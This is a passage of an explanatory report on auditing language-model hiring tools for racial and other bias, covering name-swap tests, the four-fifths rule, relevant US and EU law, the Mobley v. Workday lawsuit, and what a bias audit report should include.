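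A system can also pass the four-fifths rule and fail a name-swap test. With the Meta prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 59% of Black candidates and 48% of white candidates when the résumés differed only in names and pronouns. The impact ratio for white candidates is 0.82, just above the 0.8 threshold. Among actual applicants, a preference for Black names could also offset a disadvantage from some other detail, so selection rates could be equal even though both problems were present.

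Neither test covers what happens when one person applies to several employers. Of the people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% received no recommendations from the algorithms, a larger share than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in data from Kline and colleagues' experiment with large employers. If many employers used the same language model, an applicant it marked down could be rejected repeatedly, even if each employer's average gap was small.

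### Whether the employer has met its legal duty

According to Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which is unintentional but unjustified or avoidable. A name swap can provide evidence of different treatment, but not of the employer's intent. An instruction to ignore a protected attribute may suggest good intentions, but good intentions are not a defense against a claim of disparate impact.

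Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't prove a violation either. Bommasani and colleagues note that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation and count as evidence in court, but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. It also matters whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the same business need.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to make disparate impact a lower enforcement priority. Applicants can still sue, and some states have added their own rules. Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated technology. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but such testing doesn't protect an employer from liability.

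New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 5, 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to notify candidates and obtain an independent bias audit every year. The city's guidance describes an audit based on selection rates and impact ratios, not name swaps. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the example in the guidance seems to merge data from different positions and employers, which can hide adverse impact in a single job. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. But in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits.

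The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias, along with a conformity assessment and continued monitoring. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

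Under these laws, neither an instruction to ignore a protected attribute nor passing a name-swap test is proof of compliance. Connecticut comes closest, since its commission may consider anti-bias tests.

A name swap might not explain the outcomes in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known US case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue may have indicated his race, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Morehouse is one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to test proxies. If the college affected Mobley's applications, changing his name would not have revealed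 it.

The judge rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact to proceed. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally let applicants over 40 pursue an age claim together. It said the critical issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups in claims about race, sex, age and disability.

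Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined. It also argues that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject. The hearing on both requests is March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

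The case also shows that outsiders may learn little from a company's own audit. On June 1, 2026, the judge ruled that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday says the data the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyze age.

### What an audit report should contain

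A useful report gives readers enough detail to repeat the audit and see where its conclusion stops applying. Gao and colleagues provide much of this detail, including the system message, the temperature, the sources of the names, and the number of pairs that favored each group. An audit of an instruction to ignore a protected attribute needs to report several more details.

| Part of the report | What to include |
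|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, test dates, temperature, whether reasoning was on |
| Prompt | Full text, with the ignore instruction, company description, answer format and any limit on interviews |
| Names | Every name, how the auditor chose them, and whether the model inferred the intended group |
| Files | Number, source, known quality, possible proxies, and how many were near the cutoff |
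| Versions tested | Named and blind files, each with and without the instruction, plus repeated requests under the same name |
| Results | Acceptance rates, group gap, counts of pairs in each direction, flip rate and distance from blind, with confidence intervals |
| Sensitivity | The limit fixed in advance and the reason for choosing it, and the smallest planted disparity that the analysis recovered |
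| Omissions | Unusable answers for each group, and every comparison made, including those without a significant result |
| Actual use | Selection rates and impact ratios for each position |

The auditor should explain the limit in terms of people as well as percentages. With 100,000 applicants in each group, even a limit of half a percentage point would allow a difference of up to 500 interviews.

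Excluding unusable answers can hide a difference between groups. Gao and colleagues excluded responses that contained neither "yes" nor "no". If a model gave such responses more often for one group's names, the remaining answers could look equal even though that group had received fewer decisions. Counting the excluded responses for each group would reveal this.

An audit report's conclusion should name the measure and the test conditions. For example, an auditor might write that, with the attached prompt and 40 names, the model version tested in November accepted Black and white applicants at rates within half a percentage point of each other. A separate sentence should state how much the instruction changed the gap and the distance from blind, with a confidence interval for each change. The report should also list what changes would require a new audit.
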